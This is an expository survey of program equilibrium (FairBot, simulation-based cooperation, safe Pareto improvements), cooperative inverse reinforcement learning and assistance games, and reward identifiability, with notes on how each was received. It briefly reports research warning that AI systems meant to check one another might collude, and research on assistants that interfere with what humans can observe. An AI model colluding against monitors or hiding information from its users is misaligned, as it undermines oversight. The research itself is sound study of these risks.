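The construction is fragile because it compares text. Both programs defect if one has an extra space, or if one expresses the same rule in a different order, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". People who write their programs separately would have to agree on every character.

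Researchers in game theory also saw this problem. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) proposed looking for combinations of actions consistent with every program's conditions on the others. But *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that there may be several such combinations or none, so this method does not always determine what the programs do.

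### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues developed their alternative at a 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

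It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot, since each can cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. The argument then takes four steps:

1. By the first program's code, if B is provable, then A is true.
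2. By the second program's code, if A is provable, then B is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, each half is provable, so by the first two steps "A and B" is true.
4. The system can prove step 3 just by examining the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had found this proof earlier but had not published it. The proof works even if the programs are in different programming languages, because it depends on what the code does rather than how it is written.

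The logic does not itself favour cooperation. By the same argument, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent defects, and defects if it finds one, would defect against a copy of itself, so the programmer has to choose which outcome the program should try to prove.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and compare it to repaying a cold virus for not making you sicker by infecting your friends. Their PrudentBot adds a second test and cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. The second proof has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, which would make FairBot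 cooperate with everyone.

As defined, these programs cannot run, because no procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Barasz and colleagues noted that one could limit the length of the proofs and rely on a bounded form of Löb's theorem, an approach that Critch (2019) worked out in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. In the bounded version, FairBot checks every proof up to some length k and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. Critch shows that two such programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. This may be surprising, because each program seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end.

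Searching every proof up to a useful length could still take far too long. And if the opponent is a large neural network, there may be no usable proof about its output.

### Cooperation by simulation

A simpler idea is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. Two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018) fixed this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it passes its own code to the opponent's program, runs that program and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

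Suppose two copies meet. The first either stops or runs the second, which either stops or runs the first, and so on. If n is the average number of program runs in this chain, counting the first, then

n = 1 + (1 − ε)n, so n = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, the chain takes 100 runs on average. It always ends in cooperation, which every earlier program in the chain copies, so both players get 3.

A player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise:

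5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most 1/2.

Randomising is a better way to exploit the program. The simulated run and the real run use separate random draws, so an opponent may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in reality. Suppose it cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's expected payoff is

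3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

At p = 1 this equals 3, and its slope there is 1 − 3ε. If the slope is negative, an opponent gains by occasionally defecting. Because the curve bends downwards, full cooperation is the best reply exactly when ε is at most 1/3. With ε = 0.4, for example, always defecting earns 2.6, but cooperating five times in six earns about 3.02. A cleverer opponent cannot beat this bound, because its program receives the same input in both runs and cannot detect which one is real.

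Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a bound of 2/3 for a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. In that game, defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, so randomising has no advantage over always defecting. With a payoff of 5, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, which rewards a player who gets the other to cooperate by cooperating in the simulation and then defects.

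The choice of ε trades computation against losses to defectors. At 1/3, the chain averages only three runs, but an unconditional defector gets 2.33 while the program gets 0.67. At 0.01, these payoffs are 1.04 and 0.99, but the chain takes much more computation. Unlike FairBot, the program can always lose a little to a defector.

Oesterheld proved that the simulating program also cooperates with FairBot and, if ε is small enough for PrudentBot's second test, with PrudentBot. The simulating program is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, so their mutual cooperation follows from Löb's theorem as before. Tennenholtz's program, by contrast, defects against all of them.

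### Games with more players

With three players, a program that simulates both its opponents starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this but can leave the program unable to determine whom to punish.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which all three players get 6 if they cooperate. If player 2 defects, it gets 11. A fine imposed by player 1 reduces this only to 8, which is still more than 6, so player 3 must also defect to bring it down to 5. Player 1 then faces two defectors and has to work out which one defected first.

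Cooper and colleagues give the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to find its place in an imaginary repeated game, then simulates all the players at earlier rounds by passing them later parts of the sequence. A program in the first round acts without simulating anyone, so the simulations end, and programs in later rounds can see the whole history. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that these programs can achieve any payoffs that give each player more than that player's enforceable minimum.

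They also prove that simulation alone cannot match Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness. Suppose Alice defects with a small probability. Two opponents who simulate her separately see different random draws, so one may punish her while the other cooperates. If the punishment works only when both carry it out, it can fail to deter her.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A player may have to delegate a game without knowing which equilibrium the delegates will reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements for this situation in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A change to the game is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no player worse off, however the delegates would have played, and makes at least one player better off in at least one possible case. Judging whether a change qualifies doesn't require estimating how likely each case is.

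In a dispute similar to their main example, two companies each send an agent, who can demand or yield, with or without lawyers. If only one side brings lawyers, it gets 5 and the other loses 5. Bringing lawyers is therefore always better, so both agents do so by default. If both then demand, they end up in court and lose 3 each. If neither side brought lawyers, two demands would lead to an even split worth 1 each, and the other combinations of demanding and yielding would have the same payoffs as when both sides bring lawyers.

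The companies agree on new instructions. The agents must not bring lawyers, but they must choose as if each would still lose 3 if both made demands.

| Agents' choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs the agents act on | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
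| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The false payoffs are essential. If the companies banned lawyers and told the agents the truth, both agents would demand and get 1 each. A company whose agent would otherwise have won 2 would be worse off. The agents act on the old payoffs, so they face a game with the same structure as before, and the only change is that a clash does less harm.

The guarantee assumes that the agents never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalises the second assumption as a requirement that some relabelling of the actions maps the outcome of one game to that of the other. This assumption is plausible for two copies of the same software, but less so for humans, who might behave differently if they knew that the danger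 was fictional.

Each company also needs to know that the other will keep its side of the deal, because going without lawyers against an opponent who has them costs 5. Programs that can read each other can be written to comply only if the other will. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses this in a method called renegotiation, in which the programs first work out what they would do by default and, if the result would be wasteful, switch to an outcome that is better for both.

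### Reception in game theory and logic

Unlike most of the theorems about influence diagrams, Oesterheld's simulating program passed the first level of acceptance outright, because it appeared in *Theory and Decision*, the journal that had published Howard's program in 1988. Critch's theorem appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which is strong evidence that logicians found the mathematics sound and worthwhile but little evidence of what game theorists thought of it. Barasz and colleagues presented a version of their paper at a workshop of a general AI conference, and Cooper and colleagues published at the main conference in the same series. Safe Pareto improvements first appeared at the 2021 conference on autonomous agents where Hammond and colleagues presented their refinements.

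Citations by game theorists are harder to find. Economists did take up Tennenholtz's idea. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses it as a sophisticated form of conditional delegation, and Barasz and colleagues cite related papers published in *Games and Economic Behavior* and *Econometrica* in 2010 and 2012. But those papers came before the safety researchers' repairs. The MaRDI portal lists one related item for *Robust program equilibrium*. This is an undercount, since several later papers build on the paper, but most of those are by Oesterheld or other safety researchers.

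In logic, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) discusses Critch's theorem as an alternative to its own approach. It cites the theorem without using it, since it leaves open whether agents based on its logics would cooperate. Safety researchers have also worked on the paper's subject, the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for agents that reason about themselves.

The best candidate for use outside AI safety is a 2020 paper by Hutter, which applied machine learning to programs with Oesterheld's structure in simple games. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which Oesterheld co-wrote, described it as the only published work on machine learning in program equilibrium that its authors knew of. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's program to players with private information, but it comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a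 research group concerned with AI safety that also hosts Oesterheld's paper on its website.

At the fourth level, Rubinstein's book covers the program that compares source code, but it predates all the repairs. The software for checking the proofs came from AI safety researchers. Barasz and colleagues wrote a program to verify their results. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalised the bounded theory in the proof checker Lean and settled a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open about what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent cooperates meets one that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent defects.

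Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs become more common over time. They treat this as a danger, because AI systems meant to check one another might collude instead. Their coauthor Bernhard Schölkopf is a leading researcher in causal inference. However, the paper does not count as uptake outside AI safety, because its purpose is AI alignment and most of its authors are affiliated with EuroSafeAI.

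Other recent work develops safe Pareto improvements. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares games that may have several equilibria, and suggests using its method to compare mechanisms, the rules that economists design for auctions and similar settings. This could interest game theorists who do not care about programs reading each other. But Oesterheld is an author of both this paper and *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* followed in November 2026.

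Co-authorship explains much of this later activity. When Vincent Conitzer began publishing with Oesterheld, he was already established in computational game theory, with work on dominated strategies dating back to 2005. His involvement shows that the problems can interest a game theorist, but it is weak evidence that the wider field has adopted the answers. His involvement also cannot explain the two journal publications, since Oesterheld and Critch each wrote theirs alone.

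In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalls a game theorist at a poster session who found it strange that nobody had defined robustness as a solution concept. The criticism is fair. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program and two FairBots are equally good Nash equilibria, and no formal refinement rules out the Tennenholtz pair for being fragile. Barasz and colleagues capture part of the idea by proving that programs like FairBot treat any two opponents alike if those opponents provably behave alike. But this is a property of a program, and a refinement would need a criterion for which equilibria survive.

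Oesterheld thinks interest has been limited because most game theorists find the setting odd, since people cannot read each other's source code. Trading algorithms do play against each other, but their owners have good reason to keep the code secret. Auctioneers often publish their rules, but then only one side is transparent, and game theorists have studied that case since before Nash.

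## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and its reduction to a planning problem

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which two players want the same thing but only one of them knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people really want.

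"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two flaws in using ordinary IRL to align a robot with a person's values. First, a robot that infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should get coffee for the person. Second, IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently while the robot watches, but a person could better teach a robot to make coffee by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare coffee is, and letting it try.

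### The game

A human and a robot act in a Markov decision process whose reward function depends on an unknown parameter θ. At the start, chance draws θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At each step both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Because the robot's payoff is the human's reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human by helping it learn. The designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as separate goals.

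Fern and colleagues published a model similar to CIRL in 2014, in which an assistant helps someone with a hidden goal. Their model treats the person as part of the environment, so it leaves out any incentive for the person to teach the assistant. The main conceptual change in CIRL was to make the person a player.

### Why an expert may not be the best teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a version of the game in which the human demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. If the human acts like an expert, taking the best action as though the robot did not exist, the robot's best response is ordinary IRL, in which it infers what it can about θ and maximises expected reward. They prove that in some games, a human facing such a robot does better by not acting like an expert.

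The proof uses an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

An expert makes two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects an expert therefore responds to two staples by making 90 more, and to one of each by making 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, they are worth 1 and the robot's output is worth 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

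Making one of each is better when 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The robot's responses are still optimal once it knows that the human does this, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, so although the example proves the theorem, it gives little reason to think that teaching matters much in practice.

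A referee asked whether the result depended on the human and the robot having different abilities. In this example it does, because a robot with the same three options as the human could copy an expert and do as well as possible. But there are other reasons to teach. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human steers the robot around a grid, and the robot later starts from a random place. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, while a teacher visits both good areas so that the robot learns about both. In tests with simulated humans and 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

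### From two players to one planner

A team whose members have different information is hard to plan for, because each member has to consider what the others may have seen. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a CIRL game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent cannot see the whole state and plans using a belief, a probability distribution over what the state might be. The reduction works as follows:

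1. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ.
2. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible θ.
3. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
4. The coordinator sees that action, rules out every θ for which the rule listed a different one, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

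The coordinator is a single agent in a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same return. The robot sees everything the coordinator sees, so their beliefs are the same. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's action depends only on those and θ itself.

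The coordinator comes from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, proved that several controllers who share part of their information can be replaced by one coordinator who knows the information they have in common. Control theorists had already used variations of this approach for particular patterns of shared information, according to the tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit the theorem and observe that the coordinator's hidden state stays small in CIRL, whereas in a general team problem it includes each player's private history. The only private information in CIRL is θ, which the human learns once at the start.

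The reduction finds the best result two players could achieve if they agreed on a plan in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan, and they leave open how a human and a robot would arrive at matching policies on their own.

### A faster way to plan

The coordinator has few hidden states but many actions. If the human has |A_H| actions, there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible decision rules, and the coordinator can combine each with any of the robot's |A_R| actions. If the human and the robot each have three actions and θ has six possible values, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 choices at every step.

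Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this to the robot's three. Standard planning works backwards from the last step. When the planner considers a plan for the robot, it has therefore already worked out how the robot would respond to each human action and what would follow. Since the human knows θ and the state, the planner can calculate the human's best action for each θ and ignore every other decision rule. If the robot's plan σ is to take action a_R now and to continue with plan v(a_H) after seeing the human do a_H, its value in state s (which here includes θ) is

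α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over a_H of Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_v(a_H)(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and T gives their probabilities. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each planning step takes less time and memory by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

They tested this on a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients, the times were:

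| Possible recipes | Standard planning | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.31 seconds |

The same change removes the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Replacing the maximum with an average over the human's likely actions allows for a Boltzmann-rational human, or any other human whose choices depend on how good the actions are.

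The solutions include human actions that teach the robot what the human wants. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with the meat. A human who wants soup adds a tomato. One who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because both recipes use bread and adding it could mislead the robot. Taken by itself, waiting wastes a turn, but the robot infers from it that the human wants a sandwich, and the pair always make the right meal. When the human ignores the robot's need to learn, the pair fail up to half the time. A pilot study found some signs that real people teach in this way, though Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

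### When a helpful assistant hides information

CIRL and related models are now often called assistance games. CIRL assumes that both players can see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever interfere with what the human can observe, by choosing an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects. They find three reasons it might.

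The assistant may have information to pass on. Suppose a human sees a list of available versions of a program, and the assistant knows which ones will work on the human's machine but can only hide entries. Its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work. Hiding an entry counts as interference on its own, but a human who knows the policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. It is a classic result that information never harms a lone decision-maker, and their proof extends it to teams.

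The assistant may also try to learn the human's preferences. If the human is choosing between two similar computers, the assistant might make one look like a different type, so that the choice reveals which type the human prefers. This requires a human who just picks the more attractive option. The assistant wouldn't need to change how the computer looks if the human deliberately used the choice as a signal or could send the assistant a message.

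Finally, the human may make mistakes. Suppose the better of two options is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better option, whose expected value is then 4. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because someone who knows the difference is only 1 picks the worse option 27% of the time. Neither player has private information here, so more communication would not help.

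Partial observation also removes most of the computational savings. Each player can now keep learning things the other doesn't know, so finding the best pair of policies is in general as hard as solving any two-player team problem.

### Solving larger games

Exact planning in CIRL is still too slow for most uses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that, even with the exponential saving, a robot cannot plan over beliefs quickly enough while it is working. The paper offers a strategy that runs in real time and is exact when a single step resolves the robot's uncertainty.

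*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger problems by settling for approximate solutions. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A neural network predicts the goal and the human's next actions, and a tree search uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Assistants trained with variants of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm built at most 7%. Real people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

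Laidlaw and colleagues answer the objection that assistance games work only for toy problems, but they address only the assistant's side of the original game. They fix a model of the human, based on 18 building sessions by five people, and look for the assistant's best response to it. Because the simulated human does not adapt to the assistant, the method never computes the joint teaching and learning that the 2016 theorems describe. It also depends on the model of the human being good enough.

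*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human and the assistant as separate players. In each round the human sees a new preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With 10 possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. But once the assistant's response to each human action is fixed, the human can pick the action that gives the highest reward under the current preference. Each additional response available to the human therefore tends to help less than the one before, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

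Over many rounds, their algorithms earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The objection is therefore right about exact solutions in the worst case, and faster computers will not change that. The 63% guarantee requires the human to follow a learning algorithm, which real people may not do.

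### Reception in IRL theory

CIRL had ties to the IRL field from the start. Stuart Russell, one of its four authors, introduced IRL in 1998, and another, Pieter Abbeel, had done early work on learning from demonstrations. The paper, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS (then called NIPS), which listed its poster under preference learning, game theory and active learning.

In the four published NIPS 2016 reviews, the referees were more enthusiastic about the model than about the theorems. One liked the general framework but found the theoretical results "quite straightforward". Another thought the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was. A third wanted experiments with real data, and the fourth thought the proof of the reduction was either wrong or unclear.

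Surveys differ in how much they cover CIRL. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives it a subsection and describes both results, but suggests that people may find it easier to demonstrate a task well than to work out how a robot learns. Abbeel co-wrote both this survey and the CIRL paper, so this recognition is not independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a broader survey, also summarises both results. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) cites the paper, but *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the survey closest to the host field, does not include it among its 96 references.

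IRL researchers have taken up CIRL's problem more than its theorems. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, also study a learner that shares a reward function with a human but doesn't know what it is. They cite CIRL as a model in which the players take turns, although that is true only of its apprenticeship version. In their own game, the learner commits to a policy first, for example by choosing which doors in a maze to unlock, and then learns from the route the human takes. Their theory extends Ng and Russell's description of the reward functions under which a policy is optimal, not CIRL's reduction to a POMDP. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies opponents instead.

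*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) uses CIRL as an experimental baseline. In a cooperative task from the video game StarCraft, CIRL scored 18.94, almost the same as a method that knew the true rewards (19.01). In a human-robot task it scored −54.2, against −20.2 for the method with the true rewards. These experiments do use CIRL, but only as an algorithm. Other IRL papers, such as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) and *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), cite the work, which is weaker evidence of acceptance.

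### Reception in robotics and in AI safety

The part of CIRL that has spread furthest in robotics is the idea of a person and a robot who share a goal that only the person knows. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) combines the model with cognitive science theories of how people teach, but its authors overlap with the original CIRL group. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the most use of CIRL's mathematics, since it starts from the later theory of how optimal humans and robots plan together. But its title refers to corrigibility, the safety property of accepting correction, so it is hardly independent of AI safety.

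There is little evidence from the rest of robotics. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), from control engineering, and *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both cite CIRL. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) mentions teaching as one reason demonstrations may be suboptimal, which is close to the 2016 theorem. However, it studies a different problem, in which people and robots misjudge each other's abilities. None of the three is a clear case of a roboticist using either theorem.

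Safety researchers have done most of the work on the theory. Russell, a member of the original group, co-authored all four of the main follow-ups, by Malik, Emmons, Laidlaw, Ananthakrishnan and their colleagues. Malik and colleagues gave an oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning, so their method impressed a general audience. Ananthakrishnan's co-authors include the machine-learning theorist Michael Jordan, which suggests that the game can attract theorists with other interests.

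Outside these technical papers, safety writers mostly cite CIRL as a proposal for how AI should work. Russell argued in 2019 that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites the original paper. Even Laidlaw and colleagues use the reduction loosely, citing the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and θ, when the corollary also lets it depend on the robot's belief. Without that dependence, a person could not stop teaching once the robot had learned θ.

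Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with the conversation as the game and the user's unstated task as θ. Developers already use simulated users to train language models to ask clarifying questions, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes. This resembles an assistance game, but the resemblance alone does not show that CIRL inspired it.

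## How far behaviour and preferences determine a reward function

An assistance game gives a robot a reason to learn what a person wants, but the person's behaviour may not contain enough information to determine this. When many reward functions fit the behaviour, Ng and Russell choose the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This method selects one reward function, but not necessarily the person's own.

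IRL theorists later worked out which reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. Safety researchers then extended the analysis to other kinds of data and asked when the remaining ambiguity matters.

### Potential shaping

One family of indistinguishable rewards was known before Ng and Russell's paper. A designer may want to speed up a learning agent with extra rewards for progress, without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to do this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

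γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and two states have potentials 0 and 10. Moving from the first state to the second adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward, moving back subtracts 10, staying in the second subtracts 1, and staying in the first changes nothing. An agent that starts in the first state gains nothing overall from these changes by entering the second. If it stays there, it loses 1 at every later step, and the discounted losses total 9, which cancels the initial gain. If it comes straight back, it gets 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Whatever the agent does, the discounted additions sum to minus the potential of its starting state. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the optimal policy is unchanged.

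Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, shaping and rescaling are the only changes to a reward function guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Shaping limits what IRL can infer from behaviour, because someone who loves arriving in a state and hates leaving it can behave exactly like someone who doesn't care about either.

### When observers can recover the reward

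Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full ambiguity for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. Such a demonstrator reveals more than an optimal one, because the frequencies of its choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. Let π be its policy, α the weight on entropy and T the transition probabilities. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

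f(s, a) = α log π(a in s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

is a reward function that produces π, and every reward function that produces π has this form.

With 10 states and four actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. The other 10 are free. They are the values that the demonstrator places on being in each state, and they act like potentials with the sign reversed. The demonstrator's choices show how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

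A second set of observations can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that if two demonstrators have the same reward function but different discount rates, or act in different environments, their policies together usually determine the reward up to a constant. This fails when the discount rates or environments differ too little, or the actions have effects that are too similar, to give enough independent equations.

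Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) found in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one environment can be enough to determine the reward function if actions have predictable results and the task lasts a fixed number of steps. Someone with one step left considers only the immediate reward, while someone with many steps left also considers later rewards. Behaviour at different stages of a task can therefore provide the same kind of information as behaviour under different discount rates.

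The remaining obstacle is periodicity in the environment. Suppose a worker alternates between day states and night states. Adding 5 to the reward in every day state does not affect the worker's choices, because the days come at the same times whatever the worker does. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the agent can get from any state to any other, its behaviour in a long enough task determines the reward up to a constant if and only if no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop in the environment. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, because it is a loop of length 1. They therefore advise that a neuroscientist studying a mouse's preferences build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

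Unpredictable environments are harder. If the next state is random regardless of the action, the agent's behaviour shows nothing about which states it likes.

Both papers give motives other than safety. Kim and colleagues want to model investors, farmers, doctors and animals, and to predict how a bank's customers would react to a change in the economy. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to a question Kalman asked in 1964 about inferring a controller's costs from its actions. They also cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in people's behaviour can stop holding when policy changes, because people adapt. On this view, predicting what people will do in new circumstances requires knowing their actual rewards, not just a reward that fits their observed behaviour.

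The two groups worked in parallel. Cao and colleagues released a first preprint before Kim and colleagues published their result, and then extended that result to environments with random transitions. Econometricians had been studying an equivalent problem, dynamic discrete choice, since at least the 1990s, though Kim and colleagues say that few IRL researchers knew of it.

### What each kind of data leaves open

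The main safety-motivated result is in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Stuart Russell. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in 2023. The authors' affiliations include FHI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the safety organisation FAR AI. They present the result partly as an answer to an open problem from a 2018 research agenda on aligning AI agents by learning rewards from people.

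They widen the question to include people's comparisons between examples of behaviour, a common source of training data whose ambiguity nobody had formally described. They also describe whatever ambiguity the data leave, whereas others had added assumptions until only one reward was left. They take this approach from econometricians such as Charles Manski.

The description uses five kinds of change to a reward function:

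- Potential shaping is the change described above.
- Redistribution alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. If an action leads to either of two outcomes equally often, rewards of 4 and 4 can become 0 and 8.
- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Masking alters the rewards for transitions that never happen.
- An optimality-preserving change is any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state of the given environment.

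A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions from a starting state onwards, and a fragment is a finite stretch of such a sequence. For unlimited data, the main results are:

| Data | Changes that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any optimality-preserving change |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The exact return of each trajectory | Shaping with zero potential in every starting state; masking of unreachable transitions |
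| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; masking of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible transitions |

The first row assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so an observer can conclude that any action it never takes is suboptimal. This rules out Ng and Russell's reward of zero everywhere unless the demonstrator takes every action.

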